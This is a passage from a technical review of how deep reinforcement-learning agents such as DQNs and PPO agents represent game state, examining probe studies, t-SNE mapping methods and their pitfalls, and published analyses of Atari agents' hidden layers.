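where $o$ stands for an observation and $a$ for an action. The optimal Q-values depend on the past only through this belief. Lambrechts and colleagues knew the rules of each task, so they could compute the belief or approximate it, and then estimate its mutual information with the network's hidden state. Mutual information is zero when two quantities are independent, and it registers any kind of dependence, linear or not.

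As the networks learned the Q-function, the mutual information between their hidden states and the beliefs rose for variables that matter for optimal play and fell for irrelevant ones. Networks that reached higher mutual information also tended to earn more reward.

The return-only hypothesis predicts this pattern, and these agents do learn Q-values. The fall is harder to dismiss as a fault of linear probes, but part of it could still come from poor estimation, because the estimate is a lower bound that a neural network has to learn.

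Unlike a DQN, these recurrent networks have to preserve a past observation through every later update, and later inputs can overwrite it if nothing in the loss depends on it. A DQN playing Breakout receives the whole wall of bricks again with every stack of frames. Irrelevant details can reach its last hidden layer without being stored, so there is less reason to expect them to fade.

### When reward and state come apart

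In Atari, it is hard to tell whether an agent that represents little of the state has discarded it or failed to learn. Allchin's artificial tasks let researchers measure the two separately. Each task contains a hidden finite automaton, a machine that moves between a handful of states according to the symbols it receives. In the *parity* task, the symbols are 0 and 1, and the state is whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd.

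At each step, the agent chooses the symbol with probability $c = 0.5$, and otherwise the environment picks one at random. The agent sees every symbol but never the automaton's state. It receives a reward of 1 if the automaton ends in an accepting state, such as "even", and nothing otherwise.

Because the rules are known, the best possible chance of success from state $q$ with $r$ steps left follows by working backwards from the end:

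$$V(q,r) = c\,\max_a V(\delta(q,a),\,r-1) + (1-c)\,\frac{1}{|\Sigma|}\sum_a V(\delta(q,a),\,r-1)$$

Here $\delta(q,a)$ is the state that follows $q$ after symbol $a$, and $\Sigma$ is the set of symbols. In parity, an agent that controls the last step can always win, and otherwise it wins half the time, so the best possible success rate is $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$. Allchin divides every agent's success rate by the optimum, so perfect play scores 1. Random play in parity succeeds half the time and scores 0.67.

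A linear probe predicts the true state from the agent's features. Its score is the fraction of the gap it closes between the accuracy of always guessing the most common class and perfect accuracy. The same kind of network learned to track the true states almost perfectly when trained with them as labels, so lack of capacity does not explain why a reward-trained agent fails the probe.

The main test used 153 randomly generated automata with three to seven states, and five PPO training runs on each. Allchin counted an automaton as a failure of representation if the probe recovered less than half of the headroom on average, and as a failure of control if the state was readable but the agent earned less than 85 per cent of the optimum.

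| Type of automaton | Number | State not recovered | State recovered, weak reward | Both succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 103 | 86 | 8 | 9 |
| Other | 50 | 20 | 13 | 17 |

In a *permutation automaton*, no symbol sends two different states to the same next state. No symbol erases the effect of earlier ones, so the agent has to keep a running count, as in parity. In other automata, a symbol can lead from different states to the same one. If the state depends only on the last symbol, for instance, the agent can forget everything before it.

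Of the 106 automata where the probe failed, only two had agents that earned at least 85 per cent of the optimal reward, and the median was 48 per cent. It was more common for the probe to read the state successfully while the agent played well below the optimum, which happened with 21 automata. On a separate task that required the sequence to end in 1000, the probe was 62 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the majority class, yet the agent earned 41 per cent of the optimal reward.

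The count of failures is fairly robust. A nonlinear probe found 103 of the same 106 failures. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 changed the total to 86, and raising it to 0.7 changed the total to 116. In case some failures involved only distinctions that an optimal player could ignore, Allchin also merged states that had the same value and the same best actions at every stage, but this did not change any automaton's category.

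The likely cause is that early actions get little credit for the reward. In parity, a single random symbol later on makes both final outcomes equally likely, so an early choice affects the reward only if the agent controls every remaining step. With ten steps left, the chance of that is $0.5^{10}$, or about one in a thousand. Allchin proves such a bound for agents that have not yet learned to respond to later symbols, and presents it as a candidate explanation. The training algorithm also matters. A2C, a weaker policy-gradient method, learned neither the state nor good play in a task that required counting in threes. With five times as much training, it learned both together and its reward rose from 51 to 95 per cent of the optimum, but the extra training made no difference in parity.

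As in the four Atari games where PPO never scored, agents that found little reward here also had little readable state. But the evidence is indirect. These recurrent PPO agents received a single reward at the end, and they needed the automaton's state to play well. No single observation showed that state, so the networks had to compute it. In Atari, most of the state is on the screen at every step, much of it is unnecessary for scoring, and an untrained network already makes a good part of it readable.

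## Making and reading a t-SNE map of the last hidden layer

A t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) map shows each recorded frame as a dot, and frames with similar activations tend to lie close together. A researcher can then look at the frames in one region and work out what they have in common. The map needs no labels, whereas a linear probe can test only labelled variables. Van der Maaten and Hinton (2008) introduced t-SNE in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*.

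### Neighbour probabilities

The first step turns distances between activations into probabilities. If $\phi_i$ denotes the activations for frame $i$, the algorithm centres a bell curve on $\phi_i$ and assigns every other frame $j$ the probability

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp\left(-\lVert \phi_i - \phi_j \rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2\right)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp\left(-\lVert \phi_i - \phi_k \rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2\right)}$$

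This is high for close neighbours and practically zero for distant frames. The width $\sigma_i$ differs from frame to frame. The user chooses a single number, the *perplexity*, and the algorithm searches for the width at which

$$2^{H_i} = \text{perplexity}, \qquad H_i = -\sum_j p_{j|i} \log_2 p_{j|i}$$

Perplexity is roughly the number of neighbours that get a significant share of a frame's probability. If 30 frames shared the probability equally and the rest had none, the perplexity would be 30. Van der Maaten and Hinton give 5 to 50 as typical values. Because every frame has the same perplexity, a frame's curve is usually narrow where frames are dense and wide where they are sparse.

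The two probabilities for a pair of frames can differ, so the algorithm combines them into $p_{ij} = (p_{j|i} + p_{i|j})/n$, where $n$ is the number of frames. These values sum to 1 over all pairs.

### Positions on the map

Each frame also has a position $y_i$ on the map, and each pair has a second probability that depends on the distance between their dots:

$$q_{ij} = \frac{\left(1 + \lVert y_i - y_j \rVert^2\right)^{-1}}{\sum_{k<l} \left(1 + \lVert y_k - y_l \rVert^2\right)^{-1}}$$

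This function, a Student t-distribution, has a much heavier tail than a bell curve. At a map distance of 3, its value before normalisation is 0.1, while the bell curve's value, $\exp(-3^2)$, is about 0.0001. The heavy tail compensates for the lack of room on a plane, where only three points can all be the same distance from one another, compared with 11 in ten dimensions. It allows frames that are moderately far apart in the network to be very far apart on the map, which leaves space for close neighbours.

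The algorithm moves the dots to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly the map's probabilities match the original ones:

$$C = \sum_{i<j} p_{ij} \ln \frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

Its gradient for one dot is a sum of pulls and pushes,

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial y_i} = 2\sum_{j \neq i} \frac{(p_{ij} - q_{ij})(y_i - y_j)}{1 + \lVert y_i - y_j \rVert^2}$$

so two dots attract each other if $p_{ij}$ is larger than $q_{ij}$ and repel each other if it is smaller. The divergence penalises some errors much more than others. A pair with $p = 0.1$ and $q = 0.01$ adds 0.23 to the cost. A pair with the values reversed adds −0.02, and does harm only by taking probability away from other pairs. Separating true neighbours is therefore expensive, while putting unrelated frames side by side is cheap.

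### A map of three frames

Suppose the activations for frames A, B and C lie on a line at 0, 1 and 4. With a perplexity of 1.65, each frame's nearer neighbour has a probability of 0.8 and its farther neighbour 0.2. The table compares the original distances with the distances on one optimal map.

| Pair | Distance in the network | $p$ | Distance on the map | $q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 1 | (0.8 + 0.8)/3 = 0.533 | 2.29 | 0.533 |
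| B–C | 3 | (0.2 + 0.8)/3 = 0.333 | 3.00 | 0.333 |
| A–C | 4 | (0.2 + 0.2)/3 = 0.133 | 4.90 | 0.133 |

The map's probabilities match the original ones, so the Kullback–Leibler divergence that t-SNE minimizes is zero. Some larger triangles with slightly different proportions match equally well. The divergence is 0.13 for a map with all three frames equally far apart and 0.55 for one that swaps B and C. Copying the original distances of 1, 3 and 4 onto the map also gives 0.13 rather than zero, because t-SNE uses a different rule to convert map distances into probabilities.

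If C moves from 4 to 101, the best map doesn't change, because B is still C's nearer neighbour and, with only two neighbours, the perplexity fixes the probabilities at 0.8 and 0.2 whatever the distances are. B is 1.3 times as far from C as from A on the map, whether it is three times or a hundred times as far in the network.

### Mapping a deep Q-network

Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016) introduced the standard procedure for DQNs in *Graying the black box*. They let a trained network play and recorded 120,000 game states, each with the 512 activations of the last hidden layer. At 15 decisions per second, that is a little over two hours of play. They also recorded the Q-values, time, reward and action for each state.

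Principal component analysis (PCA) then reduced the 512 activations to 50 numbers by keeping the directions in which the activations vary most. This saves time and removes noise, but it may also remove a direction in which the activations barely vary, even if large output weights make that direction matter for the Q-values.

An exact t-SNE calculation on 120,000 states would involve 7.2 billion pairs at every step, so Zahavy and colleagues used the Barnes–Hut approximation, which van der Maaten (2013) introduced in *Barnes-Hut-SNE*. For each point, it calculates $p_{j|i}$ only for the nearest neighbours, whose number is three times the perplexity, and sets the rest to zero. When calculating the repulsion between dots, it treats a distant group as a single dot at the group's centre. Van der Maaten used it to map 70,000 images of handwritten digits in under 11 minutes, a job that would have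 taken days with the exact method.

In van der Maaten's set-up, the dots start close together at random positions and move for 1,000 steps. For the first 250 steps, the algorithm multiplies every $p_{ij}$ by 12. This pulls the dots into tight groups with empty space between them, so whole groups can change places.

The last step is to colour the dots. Zahavy and colleagues coloured them by estimated value, by time, or by a state variable such as the player's position or the number of lives, which they extracted from the screen with hand-written code. Clicking on a dot brought up its frame. The colours don't affect where the dots go. If neighbouring dots share a colour, their frames share that property, but the network's training may not be the reason.

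### Distances, sizes and spurious clusters

In *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016) tested t-SNE on artificial data with known structure. When one cluster was ten times as spread out as another, the two looked about the same size on the map, because t-SNE adjusts distances to the local density of points. For three clusters of 50 points each, with one pair five times as far apart as another, a perplexity of 50 showed the arrangement correctly. With 200 points per cluster, none of the perplexities they tried showed it correctly. They also mapped 500 points of pure noise in 100 dimensions, and at a perplexity of 2 the noise formed what looked like distinct clusters.

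A large region in a t-SNE map of a DQN may mean that the agent spends more time in the situations shown there, but this doesn't imply that the network represents them in more detail. The network's representations of two regions on opposite sides of the map are not necessarily more different than those of two adjacent regions.

The DQN maps of 2015 to 2018 were made before anyone had proved that these problems are part of the method. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) shows that adding the same constant to every squared distance leaves the possible maps unchanged. In the three-frame example, adding 100 turns the distances of 1, 3 and 4 into 10.05, 10.44 and 10.77. The frames are now almost equally far apart, yet the possible maps are the same. So any map with well-separated clusters could also have come from data with hardly any separation. The paper also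 proves that a map cannot show one point as extremely far from all the others, so a rare game situation that the network represents very differently could look ordinary.

*Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE* (Li and Mossel, 2026) studies the map that minimizes t-SNE's cost function. For a large number of random points on a high-dimensional sphere, that map puts nearly all of them in a tiny region and shows nothing useful. In practice, the algorithm usually stops at a local minimum, a map that no small change improves, and Li and Mossel raise the possibility that useful maps are useful only because of this. The local minimum it reaches depends on the random starting positions. Wattenberg and colleagues mapped a knotted loop five times at a perplexity of 2. Two runs produced a circle, and the other three broke the loop in different ways. At a perplexity of 50, all five runs produced matching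 maps.

### Successive frames form strands

Unlike the points in the examples so far, frames from a game are not independent of one another. A DQN's input is a stack of four frames, and each stack shares three of them with the next. Any reasonably smooth network, trained or not, will give consecutive stacks similar activations.

At a perplexity of 30, a frame has about 30 effective neighbours. These can all come from the 15 decisions before it and the 15 after it, which together cover two seconds of play. The map then places each frame next to the moments just before and after it, so each episode forms a winding strand. Colouring the dots by time gives smooth gradients along these strands, and so does colouring them by any slowly changing variable, such as the score, the number of bricks left or the oxygen supply. These gradients can appear even if the network does not represent those variables.

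Side-by-side strands from different episodes are better evidence, because frames recorded minutes apart don't automatically share pixels. But the original emulator is deterministic, so the game may still have repeated itself.

Standard clustering methods assume that samples are independent, and Zahavy and colleagues recognised that their frames were not. *Visualizing Dynamics* (Ben Zrihem, Zahavy and Mannor, 2016) makes the same point, calling the data "highly correlated". Both papers therefore use a clustering method that assigns a frame to a cluster only if the frames around it in time are also close to that cluster's centre. Ben Zrihem and colleagues used 20 clusters and a window of two frames on either side. The method gives tidy summaries of how the agent moves through a game, but it also forces the clusters to be coherent in time, so their coherence isn't evidence about the network.

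Both papers clustered the frames by their two map coordinates and estimated value, so any distortion in the map carries over into the clusters. In *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, a review of mapping methods, De Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) advise against this kind of analysis. They recommend clustering in a higher-dimensional space and using the map only to explore and present the data.

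### Smooth value colours are largely built in

The most common way to colour a DQN's map is by value, $V(s) = \max_a Q(s,a)$. The network computes Q-values from the last hidden layer through a linear step, which alone makes nearby dots likely to have similar values. Similar values therefore don't show that the network has learned to group situations by how promising they are.

Take two inputs $s$ and $s'$ with $V(s) \geq V(s')$, and let $a^*$ be the best action in $s$. The value of $s'$ is at least $Q(s',a^*)$, so

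$$V(s) - V(s') \leq Q(s,a^*) - Q(s',a^*) = w_{a^*} \cdot \big(\phi(s) - \phi(s')\big)$$

The constants $b_a$ cancel. A dot product is never larger than the product of the two lengths, so in general

$$|V(s) - V(s')| \leq \max_a \lVert w_a \rVert \cdot \lVert \phi(s) - \phi(s') \rVert$$

If the longest weight vector has length 2 and two frames have activations 0.05 apart, their values can't differ by more than 0.1. This kind of bound holds for every network with a linear output layer, even an untrained one whose values are meaningless. A t-SNE map of the untrained network's activations, coloured by its own outputs, would also tend to look smooth.

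The bound is loose if the output weights are large, and it applies to distances in the layer, not on the map. Smooth colours on the map are therefore not quite guaranteed, but they are still only weak evidence that the agent has learned anything. Raw pixels have no such bound, so two nearly identical screens can have very different values. In Seaquest, as Zahavy and colleagues point out, a few pixels show whether the submarine has picked up a diver, which determines whether it refills its air or loses a life when it surfaces.

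Colouring the dots by the return the agent later received is a somewhat better test, because the output layer does not determine that return. The return still changes slowly along a strand, so only comparisons between episodes are informative.

The bound also guarantees only that close activations give similar values, so frames with similar values can still have distant activations. The return-only hypothesis predicts that frames with nearly equal Q-values for every action should be neighbours. If such frames fall into separate groups, that would suggest that the layer represents more than the Q-values.

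### Checks in the full space

A researcher can test an impression from the map using the original activations. For each frame, they find the ten frames whose 512 activations are closest to its own, leaving out frames from the same episode, or at least those within ten seconds. They then use these neighbours' RAM labels to predict the frame's own label. If the neighbours match the frame's ball height much more often than randomly chosen frames do, the layer groups frames by something related to that height.

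A linear probe can decode a variable that has no visible effect on the nearest neighbours or the map. The neighbours depend mostly on the directions in which the activations vary most, while a probe can use a direction with little variation.

The full space matters because a map can look cleaner than the data it was made from. Van der Maaten and Hinton classified handwritten digits by their single nearest neighbour and got 5.75 per cent wrong using the original pixels, but 5.13 per cent using positions on a t-SNE map. De Bodt and colleagues recommend reporting how well a map preserves the data whenever an argument relies on the map. One of their measures is the share of each point's ten nearest neighbours in the data that are also among its ten nearest on the map.

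The neighbour test needs the same random-network and raw-pixel controls as a probe, run on the same frames. If the raw pixels also group frames by room or level, the grouping may only reflect visual differences between the rooms or levels. Repeating t-SNE on the same activations with several seeds and perplexities shows which features of the map are stable. Retraining the DQN from new random weights separately tests whether another network would learn the same grouping.

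*An Atari Model Zoo* makes most of these controls easy to run. For each trained agent, it provides 2,500 steps of play with the raw frames, processed input, RAM and hidden activations. It has at least three training runs for each algorithm and game. Several algorithms also include the untrained network, but the DQN and Rainbow agents come only in their final form, so a researcher would have to create the untrained version.

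### A shared map of the console's memory

Activations from two DQNs can't be plotted directly on the same map, because unit 40 in one network has no particular relation to unit 40 in the other, even if both learned the same game with the same algorithm.

*An Atari Model Zoo* (2018) avoided this problem by mapping the console's memory instead. Within a game, each of the 1,024 bits of RAM has the same meaning whichever agent is playing. The researchers put every agent's frames on one map by pooling the RAM states from all the available runs of a game, reducing them to 50 dimensions with PCA and running t-SNE for 3,000 steps at a perplexity of 30.

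One comparison on Seaquest included Ape-X, a descendant of the DQN, a policy-gradient agent, and an agent trained by an evolutionary method. The policy-gradient and evolutionary agents visited similar parts of the map, while Ape-X visited a different part. This matched videos of their play, in which the first two used the same mediocre strategy.

A t-SNE map of RAM states shows which states agents visit but not how they represent them, since two agents could encode the same states in completely different ways. The researchers coloured the dots by score, but the score is stored in RAM, so some of the smoothness in the colours comes from how the map is made. The same is true when a map of activations is coloured by value.

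Distances between RAM states are also only a rough guide to similarity. When a coordinate stored as an ordinary binary number goes from 127 to 128, all eight of its bits change, but only one changes when it goes from 128 to 129. A one-pixel move can therefore look like a large change or a small one, depending on where the object is. Decoded positions, such as those from OCAtari, would give a shared map more meaningful distances.

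## What t-SNE maps of trained Q-networks showed

Mnih and colleagues let a trained DQN play Space Invaders for two hours, which produced about 108,000 states, and used t-SNE to map the network's last hidden layer activations for those states. They coloured the dot for each state by the network's estimate of its value and printed screenshots for some of the dots.

In Space Invaders, the player shoots at rows of descending aliens. The network gave high values to full screens and to nearly cleared ones, since clearing the screen brings a new set of aliens. It gave lower values to partly cleared screens, where less immediate reward was available.

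Similar-looking screens tended to lie near each other, as Mnih and colleagues expected. An untrained network's map would probably show both this pattern and the smooth value colours, so neither is strong evidence of learning.

The informative screens in the figure look different but have similar values and lie close together. Mnih and colleagues explain that the bunkers "do not carry great significance near the end of a level". A network that followed only the pixels would keep such screens apart. We should see them close together if training had removed a visible difference that hardly affects the return.

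But the screenshots were hand-picked, so they show that such cases exist but not how common they are. The map could also have put unrelated frames side by side, because t-SNE barely penalises that error. And although the screens look dissimilar to a person, the network receives small greyscale frames in which the bunkers are not orange and take up little space. A better test would compare how far apart these frames' activations are in the trained network and in an untrained one.

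The same figure is weak evidence that the layer encodes more than state value. Full and nearly cleared screens both have high values, but their screenshots are at opposite corners of the figure. If the layer encoded only state value, these frames should be neighbours. But they could also be separated because their Q-values for individual actions differ, or because t-SNE split a group that belongs together.

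*Policy Distillation* (Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2015) gives examples of similar-looking frames with different Q-values and different-looking frames with similar ones. Two Pong frames that differ by only a few pixels have different Q-values, while two Space Invaders frames that look very different have nearly the same Q-values. Q-values are the network's outputs, so its hidden layer could still represent the two Space Invaders frames differently.

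### Human and agent play on one map

Mnih and colleagues made a second map from two hours of the DQN's play and 30 minutes of a person's. The network processed both sets of frames, which formed similar structures with overlapping clusters. They concluded that the representation generalises to play other than the network's own, and that the agent passes through sequences of states like those in human play.

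The second conclusion is safer than the first. If a person and an agent reach similar screens, any smooth network will give those screens similar activations, whether or not it represents anything useful about them. A researcher could test generalisation directly by using the agent's frames to train a probe for the aliens' positions, then scoring the probe on the human frames.

### Breakout: the ball and the tunnel

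Zahavy and colleagues mapped three games and coloured the dots by many more variables.

| Game | Game variables used as colours | What the clusters follow |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | paddle position, ball position and direction, missing bricks, open tunnel | ball position and direction, tunnel |
| Seaquest | submarine's position and direction, oxygen, enemies, divers in the water, divers on board, lives | oxygen, divers on board |
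| Pacman | player's position and direction, bricks left, distance to the nearest ghost, lives, whether the ghosts are vulnerable, bonus box | bricks left, player's location |

A good way to play Breakout is to dig a tunnel through one side of the brick wall, so that the ball gets above it and destroys many bricks from there. Three clusters on the map cover the digging. In one, the ball is heading for the tunnel; in another, it is on the right of the screen; in the third, it is bouncing back after hitting bricks. The value rises as the tunnel deepens and peaks when it breaks through. Other clusters cover play after the tunnel opens and differ in whether the ball is above or below the bricks.

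Both extreme hypotheses predict this, since the ball and the tunnel affect the return. Colouring the maps by whether each individual brick is present would be a better test, but Zahavy and colleagues coloured them only by the tunnel and the number of missing bricks.

An emulator bug sometimes lets the ball through the tunnel before the agent has finished digging. The frames where this happens form their own cluster, with values as high as those of the other tunnel clusters. Zahavy and colleagues conclude that the representation is based on the game's dynamics and "not only on the pixels".

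The high value makes sense, because a ball above the wall will hit many bricks however it got there. But these frames sit apart from the ordinary tunnel frames, which suggests that the layer represents more than value. The leftover bricks may be enough to separate them. If the bug was rare, its frames may also come from a few continuous stretches of play, which t-SNE tends to draw as separate strands.

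Colouring the map by time showed that the agent kept returning to states with only a few bricks left, where the ball bounced in a fixed pattern without hitting any of them.

### Seaquest: divers without value

In Seaquest, the submarine earns points immediately for shooting enemies, but it earns the large bonus for divers only when it brings six to the surface. If it surfaces with fewer, it gets air but no bonus, and if it surfaces with none, it loses a life. Reward clipping also shrinks the bonus. The DQN scored about 5,000 points, compared with about 100,000 for human experts. It never collected more than two divers or visited the bottom third of the screen, and it sometimes shot at divers as if they were enemies.

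Zahavy and colleagues found that the map separates states mainly by oxygen level and by whether the submarine has a diver on board. The value estimates vary with the oxygen level and the number of enemies, but having a diver on board does not raise them.

This DQN played as though divers were worthless, but its last hidden layer apparently still represented them. That counts against strict compression to return, because a layer that kept only the state value would merge frames with and without a diver whenever they had the same oxygen and enemies. It also shows that judging a representation from play, as Sygnowski and Michalewski did with their Seaquest agents, can be misleading.

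However, the colours show only the value of the best action. Near the surface, the Q-value of "up" should depend on whether there is a diver on board, even if the best action's value does not. The agent had learned at least part of this dependence, since it avoided fully surfacing without a diver. A layer that preserved all the Q-values would therefore have to separate near-surface states with a diver on board from those without one.

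This explanation works less well when the submarine is deep and has plenty of oxygen. Suppose it is 30 seconds, or 450 decisions, from needing a refill. With a discount factor of 0.99, any reward the diver makes possible at that point is multiplied by $0.99^{450} \approx 0.01$, so no action's current Q-value should depend much on the diver. Yet the clusters for frames with a diver include a stretch in which the agent has high oxygen and keeps shooting as usual. These frames are the best evidence in the three maps that the layer represents information hardly needed to compute the Q-values.

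The frames around the submarine's destruction may be a second example. They form three clusters, depending on whether the submarine appears in black and white, has turned into drops or has disappeared. Presumably no action matters by then, so the Q-values should be nearly equal in all three. Zahavy and colleagues also report that all terminal states fall in one zone of the map, so the three clusters may be close together.

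Neither example shows that training created the separation. A diver stays on board for a continuous stretch of play, and consecutive frames form strands on any such map. The diver on board takes up only a few pixels, so raw similarity alone is less likely to separate the frames, but t-SNE can turn a small, consistent difference into a wide gap. A map of the same frames from an untrained network would help settle this. Even if the untrained network also separated them, the argument against strict compression would still hold, because training could have removed the difference but did not.

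### Pacman: a fixed route

The Pacman clusters are organized by the number of bricks (the dots in the maze) left to eat, and the frames in each cluster share a brick pattern and player location. The agent followed a regular route, taking the four bonus bricks in the order bottom left, top right, bottom right and top left. Zahavy and colleagues concluded that it had learned a policy based on location. In one cluster, the agent hides in the top-left corner to avoid the ghosts.

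This regularity makes the map hard to interpret. If the agent eats the bricks in nearly the same order every time, the number left, the time since the start and the player's location all change together. A layer that encoded only the location could then produce a map that looks well organised by brick count. To separate these variables, a researcher would need frames with the player in the same place but different numbers of bricks left, perhaps from another player's games.

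Frames with a bonus box on the screen also have their own cluster, so the network's representation reflects the box's presence. The box is worth 100 points and an ordinary brick is worth 1, but after reward clipping, each is worth 1. Zahavy and colleagues attribute the relatively low value the network gives these frames to clipping.

### From clusters to a simplified game

Reading maps by hand is slow and subjective, so the same research group automated it. Their *semi-aggregated Markov decision process* (SAMDP) groups the many thousands of states in a recording into 15 to 25 clusters. It also replaces single joystick actions with *skills*, which are moves from one cluster to another that can take any number of steps.

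If $x_t$ holds the two map positions and the estimated value of frame $t$, all scaled to the same variance, and $\mu_i$ is the centre of cluster $i$, the time-aware clustering assigns the frame to the cluster

$$c(t) = \arg\min_i \sum_{u=t-w}^{t+w} \lVert x_u - \mu_i \rVert^2$$

The window $w$ ranged from 1 to 7 frames on each side.

The researchers then count how often the agent goes from cluster $i$ to cluster $j$, which gives a probability $P_{ij}$, and record the average number of steps $k$ it takes and the discounted reward $r$ it collects on the way. They ignore very short visits and transitions with a probability below 0.1. The value of each cluster in this simplified game should satisfy

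$$v = r + \gamma^k P v, \qquad\text{so}\qquad v = (I - \gamma^k P)^{-1} r$$

(The papers print a plus sign inside the brackets, presumably by mistake.) To check the result, they compare it with the DQN's own estimates, averaged over the frames in each cluster:

$$\text{VMSE} = \frac{\lVert v_{\text{DQN}} - v_{\text{SAMDP}} \rVert}{\lVert v_{\text{DQN}} \rVert}$$

If two clusters have values of 4 and 3 under the DQN and 4.4 and 2.7 in the simplified game, the vector of differences has length 0.5 and the vector of DQN values has length 5, so the error is 0.5/5 = 0.1.

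Zahavy and colleagues found the two sets of values very similar, but the procedure favours agreement. Value is one of the three clustering coordinates, and a low VMSE is one of the four criteria for choosing the final model, along with compact clusters, long stays in a cluster and predictable moves between clusters. DQN training also pushes the values of successive states towards the same kind of consistency, so a well-trained network's values should roughly fit any sensible grouping of its states.

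They also compared the chosen model with 10,000 models built from random clusters, and none of the random models scored better. This is a weak test because, with 20 random clusters, consecutive frames would land in different clusters 95 per cent of the time, so almost any clustering that takes time into account would do better. The result shows that the clusters are not noise. Running the whole procedure on raw pixels or on an untrained network would show how much the DQN's representation contributed.

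### The eject test

The researchers then used the simplified model of the game to predict when the agent was about to do badly, so that a person could take over. They built the model from 100 recorded games and estimated the transition probabilities twice, once from the highest-scoring games ($T^+$) and once from the lowest-scoring ($T^-$). In each of 60 new games, they followed the agent from cluster to cluster and ended the game, or "ejected" the agent, as soon as its path was more likely under $T^-$ than under $T^+$. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Discovers Internal Models* (Baram, Zahavy and Mannor, 2016) reports the average scores.

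| Game | All games | Games without ejection | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 293 | 400 | 36% |
| Seaquest | 5,641 | 6,780 | 20% |
| Pacman | 230 | 241 | 4.7% |

These gains come from leaving the ejected games out of the average. If an agent scores 100 in one game and 500 in another, ejecting it from the first raises the average from 300 to 500 without improving its play. No person took over the ejected games in this test. The gains do show that an agent's path through the clusters helps to predict its score, at least in Breakout and Seaquest. A simpler warning sign, such as a low score so far or a falling value estimate, might work just as well, but the test compared ejection only with letting every game run.

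### Does a DQN learn an internal model?

Zahavy and colleagues report, as their main observation, that a DQN learns "an internal model" of the game without being explicitly trained to. Ben Zrihem and colleagues, who built an earlier version of the simplified game and described it as work in progress, trace the idea to the internal model principle in control theory. They write that a system that solves a control task must contain a subsystem that can predict the dynamics of what it controls.

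To have an internal model in this sense, some part of the network would have to predict what comes next, given the current situation and an action. The SAMDP does contain predictions, but the researchers got them by counting transitions in recorded games, which were produced by the emulator and the agent's choices. The network provided only the activations and values used to define the clusters.

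In their introductory example, a small grid world, an agent has to reach a ball and return to its starting point. The researchers described each state by its coordinates and mirrored the coordinates once the agent had reached the ball, so that the outward and return journeys no longer overlapped. The procedure then recovered the two journeys as separate skills from these hand-written coordinates, with no network that could have contained a model. A tidy SAMDP therefore shows that the features separate situations with different futures, not that anything in the agent predicts those futures.

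The transition probabilities also describe only what happens under the agent's own policy. A model of Breakout should predict where the ball will go even if the paddle moves the wrong way, but a record of mostly good moves contains little information about that.

The claim that DQNs learn skills has a similar problem. In Breakout, every move from the digging clusters to the later ones passes through a single point on the map, which Zahavy and colleagues interpret as the end of a tunnel-digging skill. But bricks don't come back until the player has cleared the wall, so any player who opens a tunnel does so only once per wall. The rules of the game would produce this one-way passage even if the network did not represent skills. Baram and colleagues themselves note that the skills depend on the clustering and include its artefacts, and that the simplified game need not be Markovian.

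The maps support a weaker claim, that the last hidden layer seems to separate many situations that lead to different futures, including some whose values are similar. This separation would be useful to an internal model, but it is not itself a model. To test for prediction, a researcher could train a probe to predict the ball's position half a second later from the activations and the agent's next actions, then compare it with a probe given only the ball's current position and velocity. Even a good score would show only that the ball's future position can be decoded, not that the network computes it. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, from 2025, still repeats the original conclusion that the DQN "has learned a hierarchical aggregation of the state space".

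### Ten games in one network

Policy distillation trains a new network, the student, to imitate one or more trained DQNs, the teachers. Rusu and colleagues trained one student, about four times the size of a DQN, on ten Atari games, and it reached 89 per cent of its teachers' scores on average. They then made t-SNE maps of the student's first convolutional layer and last fully connected layer, with a different colour for each game.

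On both maps, the activations were specific to each game. Rusu and colleagues acknowledge that in the first layer this may only reflect how different the games look. In the last layer they saw more variation within each game and suggested that it "probably" reflects the outputs. But a cluster's size on a t-SNE map is a poor guide to its spread in the network, so the variation needs checking in the original activations.

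The student is not a Q-network. Its training targets are probabilities computed from the teacher's Q-values,

$$p(a) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\tau}}{\sum_{b} e^{Q(s,b)/\tau}}, \qquad \tau = 0.01$$

With such a small $\tau$, an action whose Q-value is 0.05 higher than another's gets about 150 times the probability. Adding the same amount to every Q-value doesn't change the probabilities, so the student has to learn which action is better but not whether the agent is winning. Its last layer can discard the overall level of the return, which a DQN's last layer has to keep.

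Experiments with smaller, single-game students show more about how much capacity a network needs to play. Students with 128 units in their last hidden layer, instead of 512, and 7 per cent of a DQN's parameters matched their teachers' scores on average over the ten games. Those with 64 units reached 84 per cent of their teachers' scores. Rusu and colleagues suggest that a DQN needs its extra capacity during training, when it has to represent a series of policies. The result doesn't show that the smaller students kept less of the game state, since 128 units could easily encode all of AtariARI's labels for a game such as Ms. Pac-Man.

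### Newer maps and similarity measurements

In *Enhancing Interpretability in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Semantic Clustering* (2024, published at NeurIPS 2025), Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal object to the Atari maps because the games have fixed scenes. If all frames from one part of a game look alike, a cluster could reflect either their appearance or their meaning. They instead used Procgen, a set of games that generates new levels automatically, so the same situation can occur in different scenery.

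Zhang and colleagues used PPO agents, so their results are not evidence about DQNs. A t-SNE map of an ordinary PPO agent in the game CoinRun showed no clear clusters. Clear clusters did appear with an added module that learns its own two-dimensional map and groups states during training. In the platform game Ninja, for example, frames of the agent standing on the edge of a ledge lay together despite different surroundings. But the module's losses also make the clusters more compact, so the clusters are not the result of reward alone. The t-SNE maps of agents with this module changed drastically when Zhang and colleagues halved the number of states or changed the random seed.

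Training can affect a map, as a comparison of robotics encoders, again not DQNs, shows. *Vision Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) maps the same recordings of a manipulation task with several image encoders. An encoder trained to predict value arranged the frames from early to late in the task, in an order shared across recordings. One trained to imitate actions mixed the stages together, and another mostly kept each recording in its own strand. Because all the encoders received the same frames, appearance alone cannot explain the differences. But value increases as the task progresses, so the map cannot show whether the first encoder represents progress or only value.

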